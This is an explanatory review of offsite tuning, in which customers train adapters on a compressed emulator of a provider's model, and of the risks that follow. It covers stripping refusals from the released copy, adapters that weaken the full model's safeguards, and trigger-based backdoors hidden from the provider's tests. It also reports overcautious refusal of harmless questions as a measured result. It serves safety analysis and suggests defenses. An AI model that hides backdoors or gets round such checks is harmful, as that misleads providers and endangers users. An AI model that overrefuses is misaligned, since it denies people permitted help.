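# Harmful fine-tuning through offsite tuning: released emulators and user-trained adapters

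## How offsite tuning works

Offsite tuning adapts a large machine learning model to a customer's data without requiring the customer to share the data or the model's provider to share the full model. The provider sends the customer a compressed copy of the model together with a few trainable layers. The customer trains those layers on its own machines and sends them back, and the provider puts them into the full model. *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) introduced the method to protect the property of both sides and to save computation.

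Providers train chat models to decline harmful requests, but a modest amount of further training can undo this. In offsite tuning, the provider releases a working copy of the model, then puts layers that an outsider has trained back into the model it runs. The outsider might remove the copy's safeguards, and the returned layers might weaken those of the full model.

### Why neither side would share

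Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, usually from one task or field. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so the weights and the examples have to be in the same place. In early 2023, customers of a proprietary model normally uploaded their labeled examples to the provider, for instance through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A hospital that wants a model adapted to its patient records may not be free to upload them. The provider could instead send the weights to the customer, but it would be giving away an expensive asset. Xiao and colleagues cited an estimate that training GPT-3 cost more than $4 million. The customer would also need enough hardware to train the model, and GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes of memory before training begins.

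Existing techniques solved only part of this problem. Federated learning, in which many users train a shared model and pool their updates, lets users keep their data to themselves but gives each of them a full copy of the model. Methods that train only a small number of weights reduce the computing resources required for fine-tuning, but whoever does the fine-tuning still needs the whole model.

Xiao and colleagues proposed fine-tuning a substitute for the full model. If the full model has weights Θ, ordinary fine-tuning finds a change Δ that improves performance on the customer's data, giving a model with weights Θ + Δ. In offsite tuning, the customer receives a smaller, weaker model with weights Θ\* and finds a change Δ\* that improves that model instead. The provider then applies Δ\* to the original weights, hoping that Θ + Δ\* performs about as well as Θ + Δ would have. There is no guarantee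 that it will, because the customer fitted Δ\* to a different model, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that the method's theoretical basis was unclear.

Offsite tuning was designed to meet three conditions. The full model with the returned layers has to perform better than the untouched full model, and nearly as well as a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. It also has to beat the compressed copy after the customer has trained it, since otherwise the customer would just keep the copy. The copy therefore has to resemble the original closely enough to guide the training, but perform too poorly to be worth keeping. Later variants of the method mostly try to improve this balance. *GradOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) expresses it as an optimization problem with one term for performance after the layers are returned and another for what it calls privacy. "Privacy" here means a gap in performance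 between the copy and the full model. This is a commercial measure, and a copy can satisfy it while still being quite able to answer a harmful question.

### The procedure

These language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every word or word fragment, revises the lists and passes them to the next layer.

The provider first splits the model's layers. A few at the bottom, near the input, and a few at the top, near the output, become the adapter, which the customer will train. The layers between them stay frozen. Xiao and colleagues compared this sandwich design with adapters made only of top layers or only of bottom layers, and the sandwich did clearly better with the same number of trainable layers.

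Next the provider compresses the frozen middle into the emulator, mainly by dropping layers at even intervals. To keep k layers out of m, the provider computes a stride of (m − 1)/(k − 1) and keeps the layers at positions 0, 1 × stride, 2 × stride and so on, rounded down. This rule always keeps the first and last layers of the middle. Xiao and colleagues also tried pruning, which deletes individual weights, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. These methods left a smaller gap between the emulator and the full model, so a provider using them would have given away something too close to the original.

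If the provider has computing power to spare, it can then distill the emulator, which means training the remaining layers to imitate the complete middle. The training minimizes a squared error:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖E\*(xᵢ) − E(xᵢ)‖²

Here E is the original middle, E\* is the emulator, N is the number of samples of general pretraining text, and xᵢ is the list of numbers that the bottom adapter layers produce for sample i. The loss falls as the emulator more closely matches the original middle on that text, and it has no term for any particular behavior, wanted or unwanted.

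The customer now receives the emulator with the adapter layers in place above and below it. Together they form a complete but mediocre language model, called the released copy. The customer trains this model on its private examples. The error signal passes back through the emulator to reach the bottom layers, but only the adapter's weights change. The customer can measure its progress only on the released copy because it has never had access to the full model. To reflect this, Xiao and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the runs that scored best on the emulator, reasoning that a real customer would choose which adapter to send back in the same way.

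Finally, the customer returns the trained adapter, and the provider uses it to replace the original top and bottom layers around the full frozen middle. No further training is needed, and the customer's data stay with the customer. The provider still has the original weights, so it can subtract them from the trained ones to get the weight difference, which shows exactly how much each weight changed, but it does not learn which examples caused the changes.

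### A worked example: GPT2-XL

GPT2-XL, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, has 48 layers and about 1.6 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues used two layers at each end as the adapter and cut the 44 middle layers to 16. The 16 are spaced evenly, with a stride of 43/15, or about 2.87, so the emulator keeps the middle layers at positions 0, 2, 5, 8, 11 and so on to 43. Including the adapter, the released copy has 20 layers. The researchers then distilled the emulator with one pass over a thirtieth of the Pile, a large public collection of text.

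The four adapter layers contain 123 million trainable parameters, about 8% of the 1,475 million in ordinary fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA*, can reduce the number much further. A layer stores its weights in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and trains a small addition to it, ΔW, so that the model uses W + ΔW. This addition is the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is small. In GPT-3, a matrix of 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns holds about 151 million numbers; with r = 4, B and A together hold 98,304. Training starts with B at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

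Once B and A are trained, the provider can add BA to W and store the result, after which the model runs at its usual speed, or it can keep BA separate and add its contribution while the model runs. Keeping BA separate makes it easy to serve many customers from one model. Hu and colleagues estimate that a hundred customized versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes this way, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

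Offsite tuning can be combined with LoRA, in which case the customer trains low-rank matrices for the adapter layers and returns only those. For GPT2-XL at rank 4, this cut the trainable parameters from 123 million to 410,000, with almost no loss of quality after the adapter was plugged into the full model. On a single graphics processor, training with the emulator and LoRA ran 6.5 times as fast as ordinary fine-tuning and used 7.2 gigabytes of memory instead of 39.9. An adapter can be either a set of whole layers or a low-rank update to them. A low-rank update leaves the provider far fewer numbers to inspect, but it may still be harmful.

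### Refusal, harmful fine-tuning and backdoors

A refusal is a response in which a model declines a harmful request, typically with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request". *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses two questions to illustrate which requests a model should refuse. The model should refuse to explain how to blow up a house but should explain how to blow up a balloon.

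Models do not reliably draw this line after pretraining, the long first phase in which they learn to predict text. Developers add refusals afterwards by training on examples of harmful requests with suitable replies. This can take few examples. Kim and Kim trained a base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. When the safety replies contained both a stock refusal and an explanation, the model complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in each of two test sets. It was also overcautious, answering only about 40% of the harmless questions that sounded dangerous. They used a variant of LoRA, so a low-rank update is evidently enough to add refusals to a model.

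Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens refusals or adds harmful behavior, whether or not anybody intends it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), published eight months after the offsite tuning paper, is the best-known demonstration. The researchers uploaded ten harmful examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for under $0.20, and got back a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that would follow nearly any harmful instruction. Ten other examples, which contained nothing explicitly toxic and only taught the model to put obedience first, had much the same effect. Fine-tuning on popular, harmless instruction data also eroded refusals, although to a lesser extent.

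Research on harmful fine-tuning mostly assumes that the provider does the training. In *Antibody* (2026), for example, the threat is a poisoned dataset that a user submits to a fine-tuning service. The provider can screen that data and alter the training procedure. In offsite tuning it can do neither, because the customer trains on their own machines. *Surgery* (2026) lists defenses that work during fine-tuning by filtering out harmful data or keeping the model close to its original state, and the provider cannot enforce any of them in this setting.

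A backdoor is harmful behavior that appears only when the input contains a hidden trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, built one by fine-tuning the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful questions. The training examples showed a refusal when the question stood alone and a harmful answer when a trigger phrase followed it. The resulting model still refused harmful questions without the trigger but complied when the trigger appeared. Anyone testing such a model without knowing the trigger would probably conclude that its refusals were intact, which makes a backdoor harder to detect for a provider that checks an adapter before using it.

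### What the first tests could show

Xiao and colleagues tested their method on language models from three families, GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM, and on two vision models. They measured accuracy on eight question-answering benchmarks, how well the language models predicted Wikipedia text, accuracy at classifying images, and the speed and memory use of training. They did not measure refusals, which would have shown little because these language models were not trained to refuse harmful requests.

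None of the three language model families had gone through refusal training. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2 XL* model card, OpenAI pretrained that model on English text to predict what comes next. *OPT* (2022) reported that its largest model did not work well with direct instructions and tended to continue the text as a dialogue instead of carrying them out. BLOOM was also a pretrained model, and *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) lists the instruction-trained versions separately, as BLOOMZ. Because the models had never learned to refuse, the founding paper's good results are no evidence either way about safeguards.

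The risks that Xiao and colleagues flagged concerned secrecy. They wrote that they had not yet fully shown that the method leaks no information about the model or the data, and they called for research into whether someone could reconstruct either from the emulator and the adapter. Later work has largely kept the same focus. *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classifies offsite tuning as a privacy defense and discusses backdoors elsewhere, without connecting the two. *FedProxy* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did apply offsite tuning to an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, but measured only its task accuracy.

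No published experiment appears to have measured refusals before and after offsite tuning, so the evidence has to come from the method's design and from experiments on similar arrangements. That evidence is relevant to three questions. Can someone who holds the released copy remove its refusals and use that copy directly? If a customer trains an adapter until the released copy stops refusing, will the full model also stop refusing once the provider plugs that adapter in? And can the provider find this out beforehand, by inspecting the adapter or by testing the full model with the adapter in place?

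## What the design itself implies about risk

A customer's goal determines whether the danger lies in the released emulator or in the returned adapter. It also determines who gets hurt and who could still step in.

### Four kinds of customer

Some customers may only want a small model that will answer anything. Such a customer trains the released copy on harmful examples, keeps the result and returns nothing. The provider cannot then protect the people the customer uses the model against. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models in use, controls in the software around a model, such as sandboxes and limits on the tools it may use, can survive fine-tuning that removes its refusals, unless the fine-tuner also runs that software. Because the customer runs everything here, the provider has to act before it sends the copy, by choosing its customers and deciding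 how capable a copy to give them.

A more ambitious customer wants the full model without its refusals. It trains an adapter on the same sort of examples, but this time returns it to the provider as the product of an ordinary project. The victims are again outsiders, but the provider can try to protect them by testing the adapter, declining to plug it in, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, or closing the account. The customer also can't test the adapter on the full model until the provider plugs it in, although it can keep trying if the provider accepts revised adapters.

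A careless customer can cause harm without intending to. For example, a hospital might train an adapter on its own harmless records and weaken the model's refusals without noticing. The harm would fall on the hospital, on the staff and patients who use the model, and on outsiders if somebody discovers what it will now answer. The hospital and the provider both want to prevent this, but only the provider can check the model that people will use, because the hospital can test only the released copy. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) links the damage from harmless data to examples that answer questions the model would previously have refused. A poison control center's records might contain many of these. When the researchers kept the same questions but replaced the answers with refusals, the attack success rate on 520 harmful prompts fell to zero. This result fits the explanation but is a weak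 test of it, since training on refusals would probably lower the rate anyway.

The last kind of customer hides a backdoor in an adapter that other people will use. Fan and colleagues mention two federated versions of offsite tuning, FedOT and FedBiOT, in which many customers contribute to one model. A company might also build a public service on a model it has customized this way. The victims are the other users, who cannot inspect the adapter. The provider can inspect it, but its tests are unlikely to include the trigger. A customer who wants the full model without refusals might also use a backdoor to get past those tests.

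### What the provider can see

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples and the provider runs the training. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) point out in *SafeTuneBed* that the provider does not repeat the expensive safety training afterwards and assumes that the model will still refuse harmful requests. Offsite tuning falls between hosted fine-tuning and open release, in which the developer publishes the full weights for anyone to download.

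| What the provider sees | Hosted fine-tuning | Offsite tuning | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes | No | No |
| Weight difference | Yes | Yes, for a returned adapter | Only if the customer publishes it |
| Behavior after plugging in | Yes | Yes, for the full model; no, for a copy the customer keeps | Only if the customer publishes the model |
| Later use | Yes, on the provider's servers | Yes, for the full model; no, for a copy the customer keeps | No |

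Offsite tuning is designed to hide the customer's training data from the provider, so a provider that insisted on reading the examples would remove the customer's reason for using the method. Screening catches only some harmful data, but a provider that keeps the privacy promise cannot screen the data itself. It could send the customer a screening program to run locally, which would help a careless customer, but a malicious one could skip the program or run it on different data.

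Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, group harmful fine-tuning with data poisoning because both use bad data to corrupt a model. In offsite tuning, the provider doesn't receive the bad data, only its effect on the weights. Hossain and colleagues sort defenses by whether they act while the provider is first training the model to be safe, during the customer's fine-tuning, or afterwards. The provider doesn't control the fine-tuning in offsite tuning, but it can still harden the model beforehand and examine or repair the adapter when it comes back. The hardening would have to survive compression to protect the released copy.

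Even the provider's ability to see later use is less certain than the table suggests. A hospital that will not upload patient records for training may not want to put them into prompts either. Xiao and colleagues did not address this problem but pointed to separate techniques for private inference, some of which run a model on encrypted inputs. A provider that ran its model this way could no longer read the requests or the answers, so it could not filter them.

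### What follows from the method being useful

Offsite tuning is useful only if an adapter trained with the released emulator also improves the full model. Nothing in the procedure separates helpful changes from harmful ones, so it is plausible that a loss of refusals would carry over too.

An adapter can substantially change the full model even when the released copy it was trained on performs poorly. Xiao and colleagues took OPT-6.7B, a 32-layer language model from Meta, and cut its 28 middle layers to 18 without distilling them. Before any tuning, the full model answered 8.8% of the questions correctly on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions. The released copy scored only 8.0% after adapter training, but the same adapter raised the full model's score to 23.9%. Some of this gain probably came from learning what form of answer the test expects. That would not reduce the concern about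 harmful fine-tuning, because whether a model declines a request also depends largely on how its answer begins.

A provider could compress the middle layers so heavily that harmful changes would not carry over to the full model, but useful changes would not carry over either, leaving it with no product. Methods that improve transfer may well make the problem worse. Yao and colleagues designed GradOT so that training on the emulator would push the adapter in nearly the same direction as training on the full model, which would help a customer with harmful examples as much as any other customer.

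Offsite tuning also requires the full model with the adapter to outperform the trained released copy, which limits what a customer can do with a copy it has stripped of refusals. In the OPT-6.7B experiment, the full model with the adapter scored 52.1% on HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most sensible of four endings to a passage. The trained copy scored 27.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it would be a poor assistant for any purpose, including a harmful one.

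This limit is loose, however, because it applies only to the customer's task. Even there, the gap can be very small. The distilled copy of GPT2-XL scored 92.7% on SciQ, a set of science questions, against 93.2% for the full model with the adapter. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledged that an emulator with about a third of the middle layers would still be huge for a model like GPT-3, where a third of the parameters is nearly 60 billion. A copy of that size could perform much worse than the full model and still write a convincing fraudulent email.

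Someone who wants an unrestricted model can instead download an openly released one and remove its safeguards. A released emulator therefore adds risk mainly when it is more capable than the open models available at the time, or contains knowledge they lack. This is most likely when the provider's full model is much more capable than those open models.

### How far a harmful change should carry over

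A simple calculation shows what transfer depends on. Take a set of harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complies, and let L be the full model's average loss on those answers. The lower L is, the more readily the model complies. L depends on the adapter's weights, a. The gradient of L, written g, lists how quickly L would rise if each of those weights increased. For a small change Δ to the adapter,

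L(a + Δ) − L(a) ≈ g · Δ

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. The expression is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as having a constant slope near the starting point.

The customer does not know g. It has the released copy, whose gradient on the same examples is ĝ. The adapter layers are identical in the two models, so the entries of g and ĝ refer to the same weights. If the customer takes a step of length ε in the direction that lowers the copy's loss fastest, then Δ = −ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖, where ‖ĝ‖ is the length of ĝ. The full model's loss changes by about

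g · Δ = −ε ‖g‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. With access to the full model, the customer could have achieved −ε ‖g‖. The fraction that carries over is therefore cos φ: all of it if the gradients point the same way, none if they are at right angles. If they point in opposing directions, the full model becomes less compliant.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this result for a different kind of attack, in which someone alters an input to fool one classifier and then tries it on another. In experiments on handwritten digits, malware and faces, attacks transferred better when the two classifiers' gradients agreed more closely and when the second classifier had large gradients. By the same reasoning, if a full model's refusals barely respond to small changes in the adapter, its ‖g‖ is small and it would be harder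 to damage, whatever emulator the customer used.

An invented example with only two adapter weights shows how this might play out. Suppose the gradients are as follows, each with a length of 5:

| Training examples | Full model's gradient | Released copy's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | (3, 4) | (4, 3) |
| Harmful requests with complying answers | (4, −3) | (−3, −4) |

A customer who trains on the medical questions with a step of length 0.1 changes the adapter by Δ = (−0.08, −0.06). The copy's loss on those questions falls by 4 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.06 = 0.50. The full model's loss falls by 3 × 0.08 + 4 × 0.06 = 0.48, which is 96% of the reduction that training the full model directly would have achieved, so the emulator is excellent by ordinary measures.

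A customer who trains on the harmful examples changes the adapter by Δ = (0.06, 0.08). The copy's loss again falls by 0.50, so the attack looks completely successful to the customer. In the full model, the change is 4 × 0.06 − 3 × 0.08 = 0, so the refusals are unaffected.

The medical adapter has a side effect, though. It changes the full model's loss on the harmful examples by 4 × (−0.08) − 3 × (−0.06) = −0.14, which makes the full model somewhat more likely to comply. Training directly on the full model would have given Δ = (−0.06, −0.08) and left this loss unchanged. The side effect comes entirely from the small error in the emulator's gradient. With other numbers, the error could have strengthened the refusals instead, but the example shows how a careless customer might do damage in offsite tuning that ordinary fine-tuning would have avoided.

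### Why refusals may not follow the pattern

In the example, the emulator was accurate on medical questions but useless for predicting refusals. There is reason to think real emulators could behave this way, though only experiments can show whether they do. Yao and colleagues approximate the error in the emulator's gradient as the compression error multiplied by the loss's second derivative, which measures how quickly the gradient changes. Both the gradient and the second derivative depend on the data used to compute them. A provider that compresses its model to keep this error small on one sample of text therefore has no guarantee that the error will be small on harmful requests, unless the sample includes some.

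The closest evidence that compression can affect refusals differently from other abilities comes from models that run one block of layers several times. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) tests such models with fewer rounds than usual, which resembles dropping layers. When the rounds were halved from four to two, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89% of its accuracy on school mathematics problems, but the share of harmful requests it helped with rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. A simple classifier reading the model's internal state could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones after a single round, so the information needed to recognise harmful requests was still there even though the model refused fewer of them. In a version with 2.6 billion parameters, the share rose only from 3.5% to 5.4%. Emulators also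 differ from these models because they lose distinct layers rather than repeats of one block, and distillation may restore some of what they lost.

If compression does weaken refusals, a customer who wants only a small unrestricted model has less work to do, but one who wants to unlock the full model may find it harder. A compressed copy that already complies with harmful requests has little left to learn from harmful examples, so its gradient on them will tend to be small and may carry little information about the refusals that remain in the full model.

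Much of the risk depends on which layers produce refusals. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found that safety-trained models represent ordinary and malicious requests alike in their lowest layers and begin to separate them in the middle layers. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training, to find which weights would make those models refuse. They ran six searches across one pair of 28-layer models and one pair of 32-layer models, and layers 8 to 11, numbered from zero, were the most effective block in all six. Offsite tuning compresses the part of the model that contains these layers.

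The emulator would not necessarily lose all of these layers. Suppose a provider uses two adapter layers at each end of a 32-layer model and keeps 10 of the 28 layers between them, evenly spaced. Under Xiao and colleagues' rule, the emulator would keep layers 8 and 11 and lose layers 9 and 10. Zong and colleagues found layer 8 the most effective in the block. However, the effect of keeping half a block is hard to predict. In five of the six searches, adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusals, so the layers evidently do not contribute independently.

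An adapter can weaken a model's refusals even though the full model's middle layers stay frozen and are unchanged when the provider plugs the adapter in. Refusals also depend on what the outer layers feed into the middle and do with its output. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained only the four lowest layers of six open models on a hundred harmful examples, after which between 50% and 95% of the answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They used the complete models during training, so the result doesn't show whether a customer could find such an adapter using an emulator.

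Another weakness of the first-order calculation is that it describes a single small step, while real training takes many and the gradient changes along the way. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed how this affects refusals when the training data are harmless. They assume that safety depends on a few directions in weight space, where even small movements do a lot of damage, and that harmless training starts out at nearly right angles to them. They prove that if the loss also curves in a way that turns training toward those directions, the damage grows early on at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. Doubling the training time would then multiply that minimum by 16.

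A first step that looks safe does not guarantee a safe finished adapter. In offsite tuning, the released emulator's curvature steers the later steps, so the adapter may end up somewhere that ordinary fine-tuning would not have taken it. How well the theory describes actual adapters is uncertain. The researchers' measure of overlap with the sensitive directions broadly tracked how harmful a model became after full fine-tuning, but did not clearly do so after LoRA.

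### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Inspection has a theoretical limit in detecting backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who controls the random numbers used in training can give some simple classifiers a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain problems in cryptography and statistics have no efficient solution. It covers networks with a single hidden layer and a similarly simple method based on random features. It does not show that someone could do the same with a large language model's adapter, let alone without seeing the layers that the adapter will join.

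Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that this kind of concealment is impossible if the attacker can influence the model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. Training that successfully installs a backdoor is also a way of learning which inputs trigger it, so a defender who has the model's weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the trigger rule. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

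This gives hosted fine-tuning an advantage over offsite tuning, in principle. A customer who only uploads data is largely limited to the kind of attack Kaneko's proof covers. A customer who returns weights could have chosen the random numbers or edited the weights directly, and Kaneko's proof covers neither case. The advantage may be small in practice, because a provider that has never seen the trigger has no labeled examples of it to learn from. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss one remedy, a cryptographic proof that the training followed an agreed procedure with properly chosen random numbers. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training, and it would not show whether the customer's data were harmless.

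## Experiments on stripping a compressed copy of its refusals

A customer who keeps the released copy and returns nothing wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is capable enough to give useful answers. Compression may remove some refusals by itself, and fine-tuning can remove more, but compression also makes the copy less capable. Researchers have measured all of these effects in other settings, and how far their results apply to emulators depends mainly on how similar their compressed models are to one.

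### What removing layers does to refusals

In the closest match, *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers from four instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They removed two of 16 layers from Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, four of 24 from SmolLM2-1.7B, and seven of 28 from Qwen2.5-1.5B. They gave each model 100 unsafe requests and 100 harmless ones. The original models refused 66% to 97% of the unsafe requests, but the models with layers removed refused only 29% to 51%.

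Emulators usually lose more layers than this. The released copy of GPT2-XL had lost 28 of its 48 layers, and the copy of OPT-6.7B had lost 10 of 32. Dhoka and colleagues also removed the layers that changed their input least, while offsite tuning drops layers at even intervals, regardless of their effect. Compression might therefore weaken refusals more in an emulator, but it would also weaken the model's other abilities more. When the researchers removed four layers from Llama-3.2-1B instead of two, five of the six abilities they tracked fell to chance. Even after the lighter cuts, the four models kept at most 7% of their original scores on school mathematics.

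With damage this severe, some of the lost refusals may have become broken text rather than help. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if a stock phrase appeared near its start, so a rambling response without one counted as a failure to refuse. One of them labeled 240 responses by hand and agreed with the automatic count 92% of the time. They did not judge whether the remaining answers were harmful.

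They also retrained the cut models on answers written by the originals, which is similar in purpose to distilling an emulator. The effect on refusals depended on whether the examples included harmful requests. The original Qwen model was overcautious, refusing 97% of the unsafe requests and 51% of the harmless ones. Retraining on a mix that included harmful requests and the original's replies to them restored this behavior. A mix without those requests produced a model that refused only 50% of the unsafe requests and 6% of the harmless ones, although its other abilities recovered about as well.

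An emulator's distillation is closer to the second mix, because it uses general pretraining text, which contains few harmful requests followed by refusals. The comparison is loose, since distillation trains the remaining layers to match internal activations rather than written answers. Still, a provider that wants the released copy to refuse should probably include harmful requests in the distillation data and then test the copy's refusals directly, because good scores on ordinary tasks would not show whether it still refuses.

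### Telling refusals from broken text

In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) dealt with this ambiguity by sorting responses to harmful requests into three groups: coherent refusals, coherent harmful answers and incoherent responses. They compressed LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which accepts images as well as text, and used another model to classify its responses. Their pruning removed individual weights throughout the model and left every layer in place.

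| Compression | Coherent refusal | Incoherent output | Coherent harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 10% of weights removed | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| 30% of weights removed | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% of weights removed | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| 4-bit quantization | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

Removing half the weights eliminated almost half of the model's refusals and made much of its other output incoherent, although the last column alone makes the model look safer. The model had weak safeguards to begin with, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how a carefully safety-trained model would behave.

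The same pattern appears in a better-guarded model. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) reports attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under several kinds of pruning. The unpruned model had a rate of 7.7% and solved 80.1% of a set of school mathematics problems. One method of removing half the weights raised the attack success rate to 17.3% and lowered the mathematics score to 68.5%. A stricter version, which removed two of every four neighboring weights, raised the rate to 25.0% and lowered the score to 39.5%. A cruder method, which deleted the smallest half of the weights, reduced the rate to 5.7%, but the resulting model solved none of the mathematics problems. Removing 20% of the weights barely changed refusals under any of the methods.

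For a customer looking for an unrestricted model, the dangerous amount of compression is enough to weaken refusals but not enough to make the model incoherent. It is unclear how much that is for a layer-dropped model. Azizi and colleagues easily found this range in models that repeat one block of layers, but they got very different results from an ordinary model, Qwen3-1.7B. When they stopped it halfway through its layers, their scoring counted 94% of its responses to harmful requests and 98% of its responses to harmless ones as refusals. It also solved only 0.8% of the mathematics problems, so stopping it there had probably just broken it.

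That comparison may be too pessimistic about emulators. Stopping a model early removes all of its upper layers, including the ones that turn its internal state into words, while offsite tuning keeps the layers at both ends and thins out the middle. The comparison does show that automatic scoring can misclassify a damaged model's output as caution. Other safety measures have the same weakness. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, noticed that heavily pruned models sometimes produced less toxic text, but warned that the text might only have become flatter and less coherent.

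### Whether the loss is inevitable

The method of compression matters as much as the amount. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights from the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and tested the compressed models on 100 harmful requests. Deleting the smallest weights in Llama 2 raised the attack success rate from 16% to 60%. Choosing weights by both their size and how active their inputs were on ordinary text raised it only to 17%. Any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, so the 60% may include some broken text.

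The second method's weakness appeared only when the researchers added strings of text designed to defeat refusals. With those strings, the rate for Llama 2 rose from 9% before pruning to 24% afterwards, and the rate for Llama 3 rose from 1% to 13%. The researchers then repeated the pruning, using harmful requests and refusals instead of ordinary text to decide which weights to keep. Under the same attack, the rates were 13% for Llama 2 and 4% for Llama 3. Evidently, a provider can preserve more of a model's refusals by including refusals in the data that guide the compression.

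Compression can even strengthen refusals if the provider chooses which weights to remove for that purpose. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes removing weights associated with unsafe output, which raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%. Patel and colleagues instead protected the parts of the model most active on harmful prompts. With 30% of the selected channels removed, Llama-2-7B refused 57% of difficult prompts, compared with 38% under the same pruning without protection and 32% under random pruning. Like offsite tuning, their method left the outermost layers alone. However, it chose what to skip as prompts arrived, so a provider could not send a customer such a copy without also sending the full weights.

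Quantization usually does less damage to refusals than heavy pruning. Chhabra and Khalili found that the internal signal behind refusals stayed in the same place in quantized models but moved in most pruned ones. Quantization can still cause failures. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes a case in which 4-bit quantization made Qwen-2.5-1.5B stop refusing and give a complete harmful answer to a plainly worded request. Offsite tuning doesn't normally use quantization, so the results on pruning and layer removal are more relevant here.

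These experiments make it likely that an ordinary emulator would refuse less often than the full model, though how much less is unknown. They also suggest that a provider could prevent much of the drop in refusals. This would help against a customer who is careless or who finds out by accident that the copy answers harmful questions, but much less against one who is willing to fine-tune.

### How capable a copy the customer gets

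The harm a copy without refusals can do is limited by its capabilities. The best guide to what a customer could keep is the accuracy of the released copies, which Xiao and colleagues measured after training the adapter. The table compares those copies with the untouched full models on two tests. Random guessing would score about 25% on either test.

| Full model | Layers in the copy | Distilled | HellaSwag: trained copy | HellaSwag: untouched full model | SciQ: trained copy | SciQ: untouched full model |
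|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 20 of 48 | Yes | 35.8% | 40.0% | 92.7% | 83.2% |
| OPT-1.3B | 12 of 24 | Yes | 37.0% | 41.5% | 92.2% | 84.4% |
| OPT-6.7B | 22 of 32 | No | 27.9% | 50.5% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 16 of 30 | No | 35.9% | 46.3% | 85.7% | 90.0% |

On HellaSwag, the copy of OPT-6.7B scored 2.9 points above guessing and the full model scored 25.5, so the copy kept about 11% of the full model's advantage over guessing. The distilled copies of GPT2-XL and OPT-1.3B kept 72% and 73%. The copy of BLOOM-7.1B kept 51% without distillation, even though it had a smaller share of its original layers than the copy of OPT-6.7B. A provider therefore can't predict how capable a copy will be from the number of layers it keeps.

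Training a compressed copy on a task can more than make up for the performance lost to compression on that task. After training, the copy of GPT2-XL did better than the untouched full model on four of the eight question-answering tests and matched it on a fifth, while the copy of OPT-1.3B did better than its full model on six and matched it on one. Part of that improvement comes from familiarity with the form of the test, but a customer with a narrow harmful purpose would also be training on the task it cares about, and would have little reason to mind if the copy got worse at everything else.

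Distillation is the main reason for these good results. It lowered the trained GPT2-XL copy's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, from 30.48 to 17.64. The full model with the returned adapter also improved, but by less, so the gap between the two shrank from 10.8 points to 2.7.

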